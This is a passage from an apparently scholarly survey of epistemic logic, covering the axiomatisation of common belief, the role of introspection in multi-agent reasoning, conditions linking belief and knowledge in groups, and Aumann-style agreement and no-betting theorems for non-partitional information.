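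Three agents can violate this axiom. Suppose three colleagues have a meeting on Thursday. The first is sure it is on Monday, the second on Tuesday, and the third on Wednesday. Each is also sure that her date is common belief among the three. Let s be the actual state, and let m, t and w be states where the meeting is on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, respectively, and everyone knows it.

| | s | m | t | w |
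|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | {m} | {m} | {t} | {w} |
| Agent 2 | {t} | {m} | {t} | {w} |
| Agent 3 | {w} | {m} | {t} | {w} |
| Reachable set | {m, t, w} | {m} | {t} | {w} |

All three correspondences satisfy KD45. But m, t and w are reachable from s, and no reachable state reaches two of them. Of the events "not on Monday", "not on Tuesday" and "not on Wednesday", the last two are common belief at m, and two are also common belief at t and at w. So at s it is common belief that at least two of these events are common belief. None of them is common belief at s, though, because for each event one of the colleagues is sure that it is false. If the third colleague left the group, w would no longer be reachable from s, and "not on Wednesday" would be common belief between the other two.

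### A different logic for each number of agents

The logician Andreas Herzig conjectured that D, 4 and C(Cφ → φ) were the whole logic of common belief among KD45 agents. According to Ågotnes, he called this "the most important open problem in epistemic logic". The two-agent axiom holds in every group of two KD45 agents, but it does not follow from those three axioms, because the three colleagues' common belief satisfies all three and violates the two-agent axiom. The conjecture is therefore false for groups of two.

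Ågotnes proves that, for each n ≥ 2, adding C(Cφ → φ) and the axiom for n agents to KD4 gives a sound and complete logic of common belief among n KD45 agents. The language of this logic has an operator for common belief but none for individual belief.

To prove completeness for two agents, we must find, for any consistent sentence φ, a model with two KD45 agents in which φ is true at some state. Ågotnes starts from a canonical model with one relation, which represents common belief. We then have to construct belief relations for two agents so that chains of steps along them reproduce this relation. We cannot just assign each arrow to one agent, because an arrow may stand for a chain that includes steps along both agents' relations.

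Every state other than the starting state has an arrow to itself, because of C(Cφ → φ). Suppose agent 1 takes a step to such a state s. The construction replaces s with a cluster of copies, one for each arrow that leaves s. At every copy, agent 1 considers the whole cluster possible, and agent 2 considers possible the cluster that replaces the state at the end of that copy's arrow. The agents swap roles in that next cluster, and again in each one after it. An agent's possibility set is then the same at every state she considers possible, as KD45 requires. To follow an arrow out of s, agent 1 steps to the copy for that arrow, and agent 2 then takes the arrow. The copies of s therefore reach copies of exactly the states that s originally reached.

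The starting state may have no arrow to itself, so this method does not work there. Each agent can consider only one cluster possible at the start, so every state needed to make φ true must be reachable through one of two clusters. Since φ is finite, we can list these states, one for each negated common-belief statement in φ. If the list has more than two states, the two-agent axiom gives, for any three of them, a state reachable from the start that reaches two of the three. We replace those two with this state, which shortens the list, and by transitivity the removed states remain reachable. We repeat this until at most two states are left, then assign them to different agents. With n agents, we can stop when the list has at most n states.

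Adding agents makes the logic weaker. A group that violates the two-agent axiom has at least three members, so formulas that don't refer to individual agents can still give information about the group's size. When the number of agents has no upper limit, KD4 needs only the additional axiom C(Cφ → φ), so Herzig's conjecture is correct for groups of unspecified size. The completeness result does not extend to a single agent, because the construction needs two alternating agents. For one agent, common belief is the same as individual belief and satisfies the full axiom 5, which the weaker axioms do not imply.

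Some authors count E as common belief only if E is also true, which amounts to adding ω to its own reachable set. With two or more KD45 agents, the logic is then S4, and the two special axioms are redundant because both follow from truth. Ågotnes and Wáng observe that this definition behaves more regularly but fits poorly with the idea that beliefs can be false. The definition also leaves the false common belief at w3 without a name.

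### Reasoning about others without introspection

Individual introspection also has critics, so it would be useful to know how often reasoning about other people depends on it. In *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?*, Ding, Holliday and Zhang (2019) start from the observation that many familiar arguments never use introspection. In the barbecue example, if Cathy and Mark are messy, Jennifer is clean, and nobody reached for a napkin at the first bell, Cathy can reason from four facts.

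1. Mark knows that at least one of the three is messy.
2. Mark can see that Jennifer is clean.
3. If Cathy were clean, Mark would see that too.
4. Mark did not know at the first bell that he was messy.

If Cathy were clean, Mark would have known that he was the messy one. He did not know this, so Cathy is messy. She reasons about what Mark knows, but not about her own knowledge or what Mark knows of his. Ding and colleagues write out this argument in the minimal logic K.

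They call a sentence agent-alternating if an agent's operator never falls within the scope of another operator of the same agent without a different agent's operator in between. "Ann believes that Bob believes that Ann believes p" is agent-alternating, but "Ann believes that Ann believes p" is not. Neither is "Ann believes that Bob believes p and that Ann believes q", because Bob's operator applies only to p and so doesn't come between Ann's two operators.

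The main theorem is that adding both 4 and 5 to K or to KD gives no new agent-alternating theorems. So an agent-alternating sentence is derivable in KD45 only if it is already derivable in KD, which adds only the consistency axiom D to K.

The proof turns any model with serial correspondences into a KD45 model without changing which agent-alternating sentences are true at the starting state. Each state of the new model is a history, which is a sequence of steps in the old model where no agent takes two steps in a row. Suppose Ann took the last step in a history. Her operator cannot directly follow itself in an agent-alternating sentence, so we never need to know what she considers possible after that step to evaluate the sentence. We can therefore choose her possibility set there freely, and we choose the one she had before the step. Her possibility set is then the same at every state she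 considers possible, so her correspondence satisfies 4 and 5. Any agent-alternating sentence that is false somewhere in a serial model is therefore false in some KD45 model.

If agents have both kinds of introspection, every sentence is equivalent to an agent-alternating one. Without both kinds, some sentences have no such equivalent. Someone who doubts introspection can accept the theorem, but may want to say things about agents that no agent-alternating sentence can express.

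The theorem fails for knowledge, because the truth axiom lets us remove the middle operator. If Bob knows that Ann does not know E, then she does not know E. In S4, we can therefore derive the agent-alternating sentence "if Ann knows E, then Ann knows that Bob does not know that she does not know E." The truth axiom alone does not imply this sentence. Let Ann be the observer of the distant tree, let Bob know its exact height, and let E be the event that it is at least 10 units tall. If the height is 11, Ann knows E. But she considers a height of 10 possible, and at that height she would not know E and Bob would know that she did not. So at 11 she does not know that Bob does not know that she does not know E.

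Ding and colleagues find a smaller class of sentences for which introspection makes no difference to knowledge either. In these sentences, an agent's operator never appears inside another of her own, even with other agents' operators in between. For such sentences, T alone has the same theorems as S5. But with two agents, the restriction allows at most two nested operators, so it excludes "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows E".

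A common-belief operator brings introspection back in for belief as well. Common belief in E includes Ann's believing that she believes E, so the operator covers chains that agent-alternating sentences leave out. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the correspondence

P(x) = {y, z}, P(y) = {y}, P(z) = {z},

and let E be true only at z. At x, both are undecided about E. At y, E is false, and at z it is common belief. So at x it is common belief that if E is true, then E is common belief. This is impossible for agents who satisfy 5. If Ann considers both y and z possible at x, she must also consider y possible at z, and then E is true at z without being common belief. Axiom 5 therefore affects what we can derive even when the common-belief operator never combines with an individual's operator.

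Positive introspection matters too. Suppose Ann is certain of y at x and certain of z at y and z, and E is true everywhere except at z. At every state, Bob is certain of a fourth state, v, and at v Ann is also certain of v. At x, Ann believes E, Bob believes E, Ann believes that Bob believes E, Bob believes that Ann believes E, and so on through every level at which the agents alternate. But Ann does not believe that she believes E, because at y she is certain of z, where E is false. E is therefore not common belief. To separate KD4 from KD, Ding and colleagues use a model of this kind and a sentence in which the operators for common and individual belief are nested within each other. They leave open whether a sentence without such nesting could also separate the two logics.

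This gap between common belief and its agent-alternating levels cannot arise among KD45 agents, because any state an agent can reach in two consecutive steps, she can also reach in one. Lismont and Mongin note that Aumann's chains alternate between the two agents, and that with partitions this does not change what is common knowledge.

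## Truth among several agents and weaker substitutes for it

For a single agent, the truth axiom concerns only how her beliefs relate to the world. In a group, it also limits what she can think about the others. If agent i knows that agent j knows E, then i knows E too:

K_i K_j E ⊆ K_i E.

When agents have partitions, if i knows that j knows E, then i also knows E. This is because K_j E ⊆ E by the truth axiom, and by monotonicity i knows whatever follows from something she knows. The same holds for longer chains, so if agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows that agent 3 knows E, then all three know E.

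This would not follow if the agents merely happened to be right. In *How We Can Agree to Disagree*, Collins gives an example with three states. Agent 1 always considers w1, w2 and w3 possible, and agent 2 always considers only w1 and w2 possible. The actual state is w1, where neither has a false belief. Agent 1 believes that agent 2 believes {w1, w2}, but does not believe {w1, w2} herself, because she thinks the state could be w3, where agent 2 would be wrong.

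Agent 1 can safely adopt agent 2's belief only if agent 2 is right at every state that agent 1 considers possible. The truth axiom guarantees this because it holds at all states. The event that nobody has a false belief is therefore Ω, the set of all states, which is always common knowledge. Bonanno and Nehring, in *Varieties of Interpersonal Compatibility of Beliefs*, conclude that assuming truth for each agent also means assuming common knowledge that everyone is right.

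Collins thinks this is too much to assume of rational people. Evidence can mislead anyone, so an agent whose firm beliefs are all true has been lucky as well as rational. Collins suspects that many economists are unworried because they describe evidence by how things look. I can hardly be wrong that an object looks yellow to me, even if it isn't yellow. Collins replies that agents also need beliefs about the object itself, and that philosophers have tried and failed to derive statements about things from statements about appearances. A modeller could answer that the agent need only give "it is yellow" a high probability. This keeps the truth axiom, but the agent can then be certain of very little outside her own mind.

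### How much one agent's beliefs reveal about another's

Lehrer and Samet (2024), in *Interpersonal Independence of Knowledge and Belief*, compare S5 knowledge with KD45 belief. They consider sentences about one agent's beliefs, which combine statements of the form "agent 1 believes that …" using "not", "and" and "or". The part after "that" can be any claim, including one about other people's beliefs. They prove that any consistent sentence about agent 1's beliefs is compatible with any consistent sentence about agent 2's.

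To prove this, they build a state at which both descriptions are true.

1. Take a KD45 model in which the description of agent 1 is true at some state x, and a separate one in which the description of agent 2 is true at some state y.
2. Put the two models side by side and add a new state z.
3. At z, let agent 1 consider possible exactly what she considers possible at x, and let agent 2 consider possible exactly what she considers possible at y.

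No chain leads from either old model to the other or to z, so every sentence keeps its truth value at the old states. Agent 1 therefore has the same beliefs at z as at x, and agent 2 the same beliefs at z as at y. No agent considers z possible, but KD45 allows such states. The actual state of the three colleagues who disagree about the day of their meeting has the same structure.

The construction fails for knowledge because z would have to belong to both agents' possibility sets. The result fails too, because a sentence about Alice's knowledge can imply one about Bob's. If Alice knows that the black horse won the race, then it won, so Bob does not know that it lost.

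Knowledge still has a weaker kind of independence. Lehrer and Samet prove that a sentence about agent 1's knowledge is never equivalent to one about agent 2's, unless both are theorems or both are contradictions. Suppose two such sentences were equivalent. An S5 agent knows what she does and does not know, so wherever the sentences were true, both agents would know this. The sentences would then express a self-evident event in every model. But for any sentence that is neither a theorem nor a contradiction, Lehrer and Samet construct a model in which every state is reachable from every other and the sentence is true at one state and false at another. In such a model only Ω and the empty event are self-evident, so the two sentences cannot be equivalent.

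To build the model, they take two models, one with a state where the sentence is true and one with a state where it is false. They enlarge both and join them much as Simon did, far enough from those two states that the sentence keeps its truth value at each.

### Between truth and independence

A modeller who wants agents to be fallible, but their beliefs to constrain one another to some extent, can assume some consequences of the truth axiom without assuming the axiom itself. Bonanno and Nehring compare several of these consequences, including the four in the table. Each applies to all agents i and j and all events E.

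| Condition | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | B_i E ⊆ ¬B_j ¬E | No one believes what another believes to be false |
| Accuracy about others | B_i B_j E ⊆ B_j E | Whatever i believes that j believes, j does believe |
| Sharing | B_i B_j E ⊆ B_i E | Whatever i believes that j believes, i believes too |
| Accuracy about common belief | B_i CB E ⊆ CB E | Whatever i believes to be common belief is common belief |

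Accuracy about others' beliefs and sharing are independent. Suppose agent 1 is always sure that the earth is flat and agent 2 is always sure that it is round. They are right about each other's beliefs, but neither believes that the other agrees about the earth's shape, so sharing fails. For the opposite case, take three states a, b and c. At a both agents are sure of a, and at c both are sure of c. At b agent 1 is sure of a and agent 2 is sure of c. Each believes that the other agrees with her, so sharing holds, but at b both are wrong about the other's beliefs.

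For KD45 agents, compatibility implies accuracy about others. If j does not believe E, then by negative introspection she believes that she does not. By compatibility, i then cannot believe that j believes E. Bonanno and Nehring add that compatibility implies all the other conditions, but it does not imply sharing. In Collins's example, the two agents' possibility sets always overlap, so compatibility holds, but agent 1 does not share agent 2's belief in {w1, w2}.

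Accuracy about common belief is much weaker, since people who disagree about nearly everything can satisfy it. Bonanno and Nehring nevertheless show that, for a group of KD45 agents, it is equivalent to negative introspection of common belief.

- Suppose the agents are accurate about common belief and E is not common belief. Then no agent believes that it is. By negative introspection, each agent believes that she does not believe this. She also knows that if E were common belief she would believe that it was, so she believes that E is not common belief. The event that E is not common belief is therefore evident, and so it is itself common belief.
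- Conversely, suppose common belief satisfies negative introspection and E is not common belief. Then everyone believes that E is not common belief. Since their beliefs are consistent, no one believes that it is.

The man who misspells the philosopher's name violates this condition by believing that they both accept his spelling.

### Knowledge and belief in one model

Bonanno and Nehring study what separates common belief from common knowledge using Battigalli and Bonanno's framework, where each agent i has both an information partition and a KD45 correspondence P_i. Each agent believes everything she knows and knows what she believes.

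An event is common belief at ω if it contains P*(ω), the set of states reachable from ω through the agents' belief sets. It is common knowledge at ω if it contains M(ω), the set of states reachable from ω through their information cells, which is the cell of the meet of the information partitions at ω. Since P*(ω) ⊆ M(ω), everything that is common knowledge is also common belief.

Let N be the event that no agent has any false belief, which holds at ω when ω ∈ P_i(ω) for every i. Common belief in no error means that CB N holds. Each KD45 agent already believes that she is right, and under common belief in no error she also believes that the others are right, and this is itself commonly believed. Bonanno and Nehring, in *Assessing the Truth Axiom under Incomplete Information*, call this condition a key component of the truth axiom, but it can hold even when every agent is wrong. Suppose the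 earth is flat at one state and round at the other, and two agents are sure at both states that it is flat. They then commonly believe that nobody errs, even at the state where the earth is round.

Bonanno and Nehring's analysis uses three conditions on the agents' beliefs.

- **Caution** holds at ω if every agent who believes at ω that some event is common belief also knows that it is. In symbols, if ω ∈ B_i CB E, then ω ∈ K_i CB E, for every i and E.
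- **Truth of common belief** holds at ω if every event that is common belief at ω is true there, or equivalently if ω ∈ P*(ω).
- **Qualitative agreement** holds at ω if it is not common belief at ω that common belief in no error fails. In symbols, ω ∈ ¬CB ¬CB N.

A cautious agent may be wrong about the world and about what any particular person thinks, but not about what the group commonly believes. For KD45 agents, as we have seen, truth of common belief means that at least one member of the group has no false beliefs.

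Qualitative agreement rules out common belief that one agent believes an event and another does not. It requires some state b in P*(ω) at which common belief in no error holds. Suppose it were common belief at ω that agent 1 believes E and agent 2 does not. Every state in P*(b) is also in P*(ω), so agent 1 believes E throughout P*(b). Because common belief in no error holds at b, agent 1's beliefs are true throughout P*(b), so E is true at all these states. At b, agent 2 considers only states in P*(b) possible, so agent 2 believes E there. But b is in P*(ω), so it cannot be common belief at ω that agent 2 does not believe E.

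### Four theorems

Bonanno and Nehring prove the following.

1. Caution is common knowledge exactly when negative introspection of common belief is common knowledge. Both are also equivalent to common knowledge that whatever the agents commonly believe, they commonly know that they commonly believe it.
2. Caution and truth of common belief are both common knowledge exactly when it is common knowledge that common belief and common knowledge coincide.
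3. If caution is common knowledge and qualitative agreement holds, then there is common belief in no error.
4. Caution and truth of common belief are both common knowledge and qualitative agreement holds exactly when it is common knowledge that nobody has a false belief. Every agent then believes only what she knows.

In the version Bonanno and Nehring published in 2000, knowledge satisfies S5, as it does here. The proofs require only that no agent is wrong about what she "knows" to be common knowledge.

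All four results follow from the same argument. Suppose that caution is common knowledge at ω, and let β be any state in M(ω) where E is common belief. Everyone then believes at β that E is common belief, so by caution everyone knows it. E is therefore common belief throughout every agent's information cell at β. The agents are also cautious in these cells, so we can repeat the argument from cell to cell to show that E is common belief throughout M(ω).

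The same events are common belief at every state of M(ω), so P* has the same value S ⊆ M(ω) at all of these states. The group now resembles a single KD45 agent whose cell is M(ω) and who considers only the states in S possible.

For the first theorem, suppose E is not common belief at ω. Then it is not common belief anywhere in M(ω), including in S. So it is common belief at ω that E is not common belief, which is negative introspection. Conversely, negative introspection makes the agents accurate about common belief, as we have seen. If an agent believes that E is common belief, she believes this throughout her information cell. If she is accurate throughout the cell, she knows that E is common belief.

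The second theorem also requires common knowledge that common beliefs are true. Each state β in M(ω) must then belong to P*(β), which is S. So S is all of M(ω), and common belief coincides with common knowledge.

The proof of the third uses qualitative agreement instead. There is a state b in S where common belief in no error holds, so P*(b) ⊆ N. Since P*(b) and P*(ω) both equal S, common belief in no error also holds at ω. By contraposition, cautious agents who lack common belief in no error must commonly believe that they lack it.

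Under all the assumptions, S equals M(ω) and lies inside N, so it is common knowledge that nobody errs. Each agent then knows that her beliefs are correct, and the single-agent argument shows that she knows whatever she believes. With only one agent, caution and qualitative agreement hold automatically, so the fourth theorem reduces to that argument.

It matters that caution is common knowledge and does not just hold at one state. At a single state, one such property can hold without the other, even when their commonly known versions are equivalent or one implies the other. In the two-state example of the misspelt name, negative introspection holds only at b, and common belief coincides with common knowledge only at a.

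### Three ways to avoid the collapse

In Bonanno and Nehring's three-state version of the spelling story, only qualitative agreement fails. Each agent now also has an information partition. Agent 1, the philosopher, can distinguish c from the other two states, and agent 2 cannot distinguish any of the three.

| State | Spelling | Agent 1 knows | Agent 1 believes | Agent 2 knows | Agent 2 believes | Who is wrong |
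|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Rabinowicz | {a, b} | {a} | {a, b, c} | {b, c} | Agent 2 |
| b | Rabinowizc | {a, b} | {a} | {a, b, c} | {b, c} | Agent 1 |
| c | Rabinowizc | {c} | {c} | {a, b, c} | {b, c} | Nobody |

At a and c, agent 1 is right about the spelling. At b he gets his own name wrong.

As before, P* is always Ω. The cells of the information partitions connect all three states, so M is always Ω too, and common belief coincides with common knowledge.

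The agents are cautious because the only event that either ever believes to be common belief is Ω, which both know. Their common beliefs are true, and at each state at least one agent makes no mistake. But neither agent's beliefs reduce to knowledge. At state a, for example, agent 1 believes that the spelling is Rabinowicz without knowing it.

Qualitative agreement fails because N is {c}. No reachable set lies inside {c}, so the agents do not commonly believe at any state that neither is in error, and they commonly believe that they lack this common belief. It is also common knowledge that agent 1 always rules out b and agent 2 never does. An outsider who looked only at what the group commonly believes and commonly knows would see no sign of either agent's errors.

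Two other examples satisfy qualitative agreement but violate a different condition. Suppose the two flat-earthers have no information about the shape of the earth, so each has the single information cell {a, b}.

| Example | Caution | Truth of common belief | Qualitative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt name, two states | fails at both states | holds | holds |
| Misspelt name, three states | holds | holds | fails at every state |
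| Two flat-earthers | holds | fails where the earth is round | holds |

In every row some agent believes something she does not know, so none of the conditions in the fourth theorem is redundant. The first row also shows why the third theorem needs caution. At the state where the spelling is Rabinowicz, qualitative agreement holds, but the philosopher is sure that agent 2 is wrong, so there is no common belief in no error.

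### Are these conditions requirements of rationality?

Bonanno and Nehring begin with common belief in no error. They deny that it can be defended as the natural extension of each agent's confidence in herself, and they use another version of the spelling story to show why. At first both men take "Rabinowizc" for granted and agree about everything. Then the philosopher looks at his birth certificate, alone, and finds that the name ends in "cz". He is now certain that his friend is wrong, while his friend still thinks that they agree. Neither is irrational, since the philosopher has responded correctly to his evidence and his friend has received none, but they no longer have common belief in no error.

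This argument seems right, and it agrees with Collins's point that one can coherently think someone else is mistaken. I cannot coherently believe that I falsely believe it is raining, but I can coherently believe that you do. An agent's confidence in her own beliefs is a matter of coherence, but her confidence in other people's beliefs has to come from evidence about those people.

Bonanno and Nehring endorse qualitative agreement most strongly. The birth certificate example does not violate it, because only common beliefs can violate it and the philosopher's discovery is private. They also prove that, if the agents are moderately risk-averse, it holds exactly when they cannot make unbounded gains by betting with each other. They would require it even after a player in a game makes a move that the others did not expect.

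Collins's example counts against treating this as a requirement of rationality. Agent 1 leaves w3 open, agent 2 excludes it, and both facts are common belief, so qualitative agreement fails. Yet at w1 neither agent has a false belief, and Collins regards both as rational. Each would expect to gain from betting against the other on w3, which shows that they assess the odds differently, but not whether either has reasoned badly.

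The same question arises if the philosopher reports what he found and his friend decides that the clerk made a mistake and remains certain of the old spelling. Each man's certainty is now common belief between them, so qualitative agreement fails. Bonanno and Nehring's condition requires at least one of the men to give up his certainty. This is reasonable if each regards the other as a competent judge of the same evidence, but the model does not include that assumption. The requirement is even harder to justify after a surprising move, since the players may have agreed beforehand about everything they thought possible and still explain the surprise differently.

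Caution has only qualified support, because it can also fail in the birth certificate example. Bonanno and Nehring point out that it can fail even between one man's earlier and later selves. Before looking at the certificate, the philosopher believes, but does not know, that he will go on spelling his name as he does. If his earlier and later selves are treated as two agents, they have the same beliefs and information as the friend and the philosopher, respectively, in the two-state example.

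They still find caution highly reasonable as a restriction on the beliefs people start with, for example before a game begins and before anyone receives private information. Even then, under caution an agent can be certain of a spelling that her information does not establish, but not equally certain that everyone commonly accepts it. One reason for the difference is that other people may have learned things she has not. This reason supports caution when private information is a real possibility, but less so when she has good grounds, short of proof, for thinking that nobody else has looked.

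Bonanno and Nehring do not argue that rationality requires common knowledge that common beliefs are true. In a group of one, this condition would mean that the agent believes only what she knows. In a larger group, everyone's information would have to exclude every case in which all the members have some false belief. Two people who trust the same misprinted map can both be wrong without either being irrational. The idea that a group is less likely than an individual to be wrong has some appeal, but it is much weaker than common knowledge that the group is never wrong.

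The fourth theorem gives them a further reason to reject this condition, even as an empirical assumption. Together with caution and qualitative agreement, the condition implies that everyone knows everything they believe. They find caution and qualitative agreement plausible, and conclude that the two together give the strongest plausible logic for a group with both knowledge and belief. Someone who sides with Collins on open disagreement could instead give up qualitative agreement and keep common knowledge that common beliefs are true. The three-state example shows that this position is consistent, but the agents in the example know that at least one of them is always entirely right, which is hard to explain unless something in their situation guarantees it.

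## Agreement and betting when knowledge is true but not partitional

Two people with different information usually assign different probabilities to the same event. Aumann's theorem, from *Agreeing to Disagree*, is that if they started from the same probabilities and their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge, then these current probabilities are equal.

Let p be the common prior, and suppose that it gives every possibility set a positive probability. Agent i's posterior for an event A at ω is the probability she gives A after learning that the state lies in P_i(ω):

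q_i(ω) = p(A ∩ P_i(ω)) / p(P_i(ω)).

Suppose both agents have partitions, and that it is common knowledge at ω that agent 1's posterior is q₁ and agent 2's is q₂.

1. Let M be the cell of the meet that contains ω. Since the posteriors are common knowledge, agent 1's posterior is q₁ at every state in M.
2. M is a union of agent 1's cells. For each such cell C, p(A ∩ C) = q₁ p(C).
3. The cells are disjoint, so adding these equations gives p(A ∩ M) = q₁ p(M).
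4. The same argument for agent 2 gives p(A ∩ M) = q₂ p(M), so q₁ = q₂.

Only the third step needs the partition. If agent 1's possibility sets overlapped, summing over them would count some states more than once, and the two sides would no longer equal p(A ∩ M) and q₁ p(M).

Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. Each person tosses it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their posterior probabilities of heads on the next toss are then 2/3 and 1/3. If they tell each other these numbers, each can work out the other's toss, and both revise their posteriors to 1/2. If neither knows how often the other has tossed the coin, a posterior of 2/3 could come from one toss or from four, so their posteriors may still differ after one exchange. The theorem implies that if they keep announcing their revised posteriors,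 these will eventually be equal.

Two agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Take four equally likely states and let A = {1, 4}. Agent 1 has the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and agent 2 has {1, 2, 3} and {4}. At state 1 their posteriors for A are 1/2 and 1/3, and each knows the other's. But the posteriors are not common knowledge, because agent 2 considers state 3 possible, and there agent 1 would not know whether agent 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1.

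The common prior is a substantial assumption. The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that people's probabilities should differ only because their information does. Aumann concedes that people who respect each other's opinions do openly disagree. This might count against Harsanyi's view, or it might be because they suspect each other of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested one such error to Aumann in conversation, that people may disregard unpleasant information. Their possibility sets may then overlap, so we need to know how much of the theorem depends on the partition.

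### From agreement to betting

A bet specifies how much agent 2 pays agent 1 at each state, with negative amounts for payments in the other direction. Suppose each agent accepts if and only if her expected gain is at least zero, and it is common knowledge that both accept. With partitions, agent 1's expected gain over M is the average of her expected gains in her cells in M, weighted by the cells' probabilities, so it is at least zero. The same holds for agent 2. Since one agent's gain is the other's loss, both expected gains over M must be zero. No cell has a negative expected gain, so each agent's expected gain is also zero in every cell.

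Sebenius and Geanakoplos published this result in 1983. Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem of 1982 is more general. If no reallocation could have benefited all the traders before they received private information, that information cannot make it common knowledge that they all want to trade.

A third result does not require anyone's acceptance to be common knowledge. Each agent accepts or declines depending on her private information, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept. In a Nash equilibrium, where each agent's plan is best for her given the other's, agents with partitions and a common prior again have expected gains of zero.

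### Geanakoplos's conditions

With partitions, all these results follow from much the same argument. Geanakoplos shows that when agents lack negative introspection, some of the results can hold while others fail. At ω, each of his agents conditions the prior on P(ω) and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. He considers finitely many states and five conditions.

- **Nondeluded:** the truth axiom holds, so every state lies in its own possibility set.
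- **Knowing that you know:** positive introspection holds.
- **Nested:** any two possibility sets are either disjoint or one contains the other.
- **Balanced:** for every self-evident event E, we can give each possibility set inside E a weight so that, at every state in E, the weights of the sets containing that state add up to 1.
- **Positively balanced:** we can do this without negative weights.

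A partition is positively balanced because we can give every cell the weight 1. When possibility sets overlap, the weights correct for the double counting that would otherwise invalidate the third step of Aumann's proof.

Geanakoplos interprets nestedness as a property of memory. The agent keeps a list of facts in a fixed order, and at each state she remembers the list down to some point. An agent who remembers only good reports violates nestedness, because the report she remembers depends on which one is good.

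His main results are three equivalences.

| What cannot happen | Condition on every agent |
|---|---|
| Agents have different posteriors that are common knowledge | Nondeluded and balanced |
| It is common knowledge that agents are betting | Nondeluded and positively balanced |
| Agents bet in equilibrium | Nondeluded, knowing that you know, and nested |

In each row, the condition is sufficient to rule out the outcome. It is also necessary in the sense that if one agent violates it, the outcome does occur for some prior, some payoffs and some other agents with partitions. The conditions become stricter from row to row, but even the last is weaker than requiring a partition.

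Four small, nondeluded correspondences show the differences. "Yes" means that the outcome is possible for some choice of prior, payoffs and partners.

| Possibility sets | Weights for Ω | Open disagreement | Commonly known bet | Bet in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {a, b} | 0 and 1 | no | no | no |
| P(a) = P(c) = {a, b, c}, P(b) = {b, c} | 1 and 0 | no | no | yes |
| P(a) = {a, b}, P(b) = {b}, P(c) = {b, c} | 1, −1 and 1 | no | yes | yes |
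| P(a) = {a, b}, P(b) = P(c) = {b, c} | none | yes | yes | yes |

### Why S4 agents cannot agree to disagree

Balancedness gives Aumann's conclusion by almost the same proof as before. If the agents' posteriors for A are common knowledge at ω, then some event G containing ω is self-evident to every agent, and each agent's posterior is constant on G. Let q be one agent's posterior on G. For each of her possibility sets C inside G, p(A ∩ C) = q p(C). We multiply each equation by the weight of C and add them up. The weights of the sets containing any given state in G sum to one, so p(A ∩ G) = q p(G). The same equation holds for every other agent's posterior, so the posteriors are equal.

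It remains to show that every S4 correspondence is balanced. Geanakoplos's proof builds the weights by removing one possibility set at a time. The proof for Ω is as follows.

1. Let R be a possibility set with as few states as possible. If ω is in R, positive introspection gives P(ω) ⊆ R, and since no possibility set is smaller than R, P(ω) = R.
2. By positive introspection again, any possibility set that contains a state ω in R also contains P(ω), which is R. So every other possibility set either contains all of R or none of it.
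3. Delete R from Ω and from the other possibility sets. This leaves an S4 correspondence with fewer states. If we have already proved the result for smaller models, we can find weights for this one.
4. Now restore R. All its states belong to the same other sets, so the weights of those sets have the same total t at each of them. Giving R the weight 1 − t brings the total to 1.

The same steps work inside any self-evident event, because such an event contains all of R if it contains any state of R. The last step can produce a negative weight, since t can be greater than 1.

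Samet (1990), in *Ignoring Ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, also proves that truth and positive introspection are enough, by a different method. If an agent's posterior for A is q given F, and also q given a smaller event inside F, then it is q given the rest of F, provided the rest has positive probability. For an S4 agent, removing from each possibility set all the smaller possibility sets inside it leaves disjoint pieces. The posterior given each piece is q, so Aumann's addition works for the pieces.

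Samet's theorem also covers infinitely many states, provided that everything an agent knows at a state follows from finitely many things she knows there. His agents need not be logically omniscient, because he constructs states from sentences and does not require agents to know all tautologies. He also shows that positive introspection is enough, without assuming that whatever agents know is true, if the prior gives probability zero to the states where somebody is wrong and if no agent ever considers every state impossible.

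Samet credits Bacharach's *Some extensions of a claim of Aumann in an axiomatic model* (1985) with first bringing epistemic logic into Aumann's framework. Bacharach derived the partition from axioms much like T, 4 and 5, and pointed out that dropping the one like 5 allows more general structures. He also extended the agreement theorem from posteriors to other decisions, using a version of the sure-thing principle. Under this condition, if an agent would make the same decision after learning any one of several disjoint events, she also makes it after learning only that one of them has occurred. If agents with partitions follow the same decision rule, the rule satisfies this condition, and their decisions are common knowledge, then their decisions are the same.

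Bacharach's principle concerns unions of disjoint events, but agreement between S4 agents also requires a principle for differences. Probabilities satisfy both principles, but Dekel and Gul point out that willingness to bet satisfies only the first, since a bet can be favourable given an event F and given part of F, but unfavourable given the rest of F.

The last correspondence in the table shows how disagreement becomes possible without positive introspection. State a is only in {a, b} and state c is only in {b, c}, so both sets need weight 1, but this counts b twice. If the three states are equally likely and A = {b}, the agent's posterior for A is 1/2 at every state, while a partner with no information has a posterior of 1/3. The two posteriors are therefore common knowledge even though they differ.

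However, agreement does not require positive introspection. Suppose the distant tree is at most 29 units tall. The observer's possibility sets at heights 1, 4, 7, ..., 28 are disjoint and cover all thirty heights. Only Ω and the empty event are self-evident, so we can give these ten sets weight 1 and the others weight 0. Her correspondence is therefore positively balanced, even though she violates both introspection axioms. Two such observers cannot agree to disagree, and they cannot make a bet that is common knowledge between them.

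### A bet accepted in every state

The third correspondence in the table satisfies S4. It can represent the agent who remembers only good reports, when at least one of the two reports is good. At state a only the first report is good, at b both are, and at c only the second is. In Geanakoplos's example, the agent can bet that both are good, winning 1 if they are and losing 1 if not.

| State | Prior | Payoff | Possibility set | Her expected gain |
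|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2/7 | −1 | {a, b} | 1/5 |
| b | 3/7 | +1 | {b} | 1 |
| c | 2/7 | −1 | {b, c} | 1/5 |

At a she has forgotten the bad report. She gives b a probability of 3/5 and a a probability of 2/5, so she expects to gain 1/5. The same happens at c. She therefore accepts at every state, but her average gain is

−2/7 + 3/7 − 2/7 = −1/7.

Without any information she would decline and lose nothing, so knowing more has made her worse off, which cannot happen to someone whose information is partitional.

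If her opponent has no information, he expects to gain 1/7 and always accepts. Because both accept at every state, it is common knowledge that they are betting, and both expect to gain. The agent knows at least as much as her opponent at every state, and strictly more at some, yet she loses on average.

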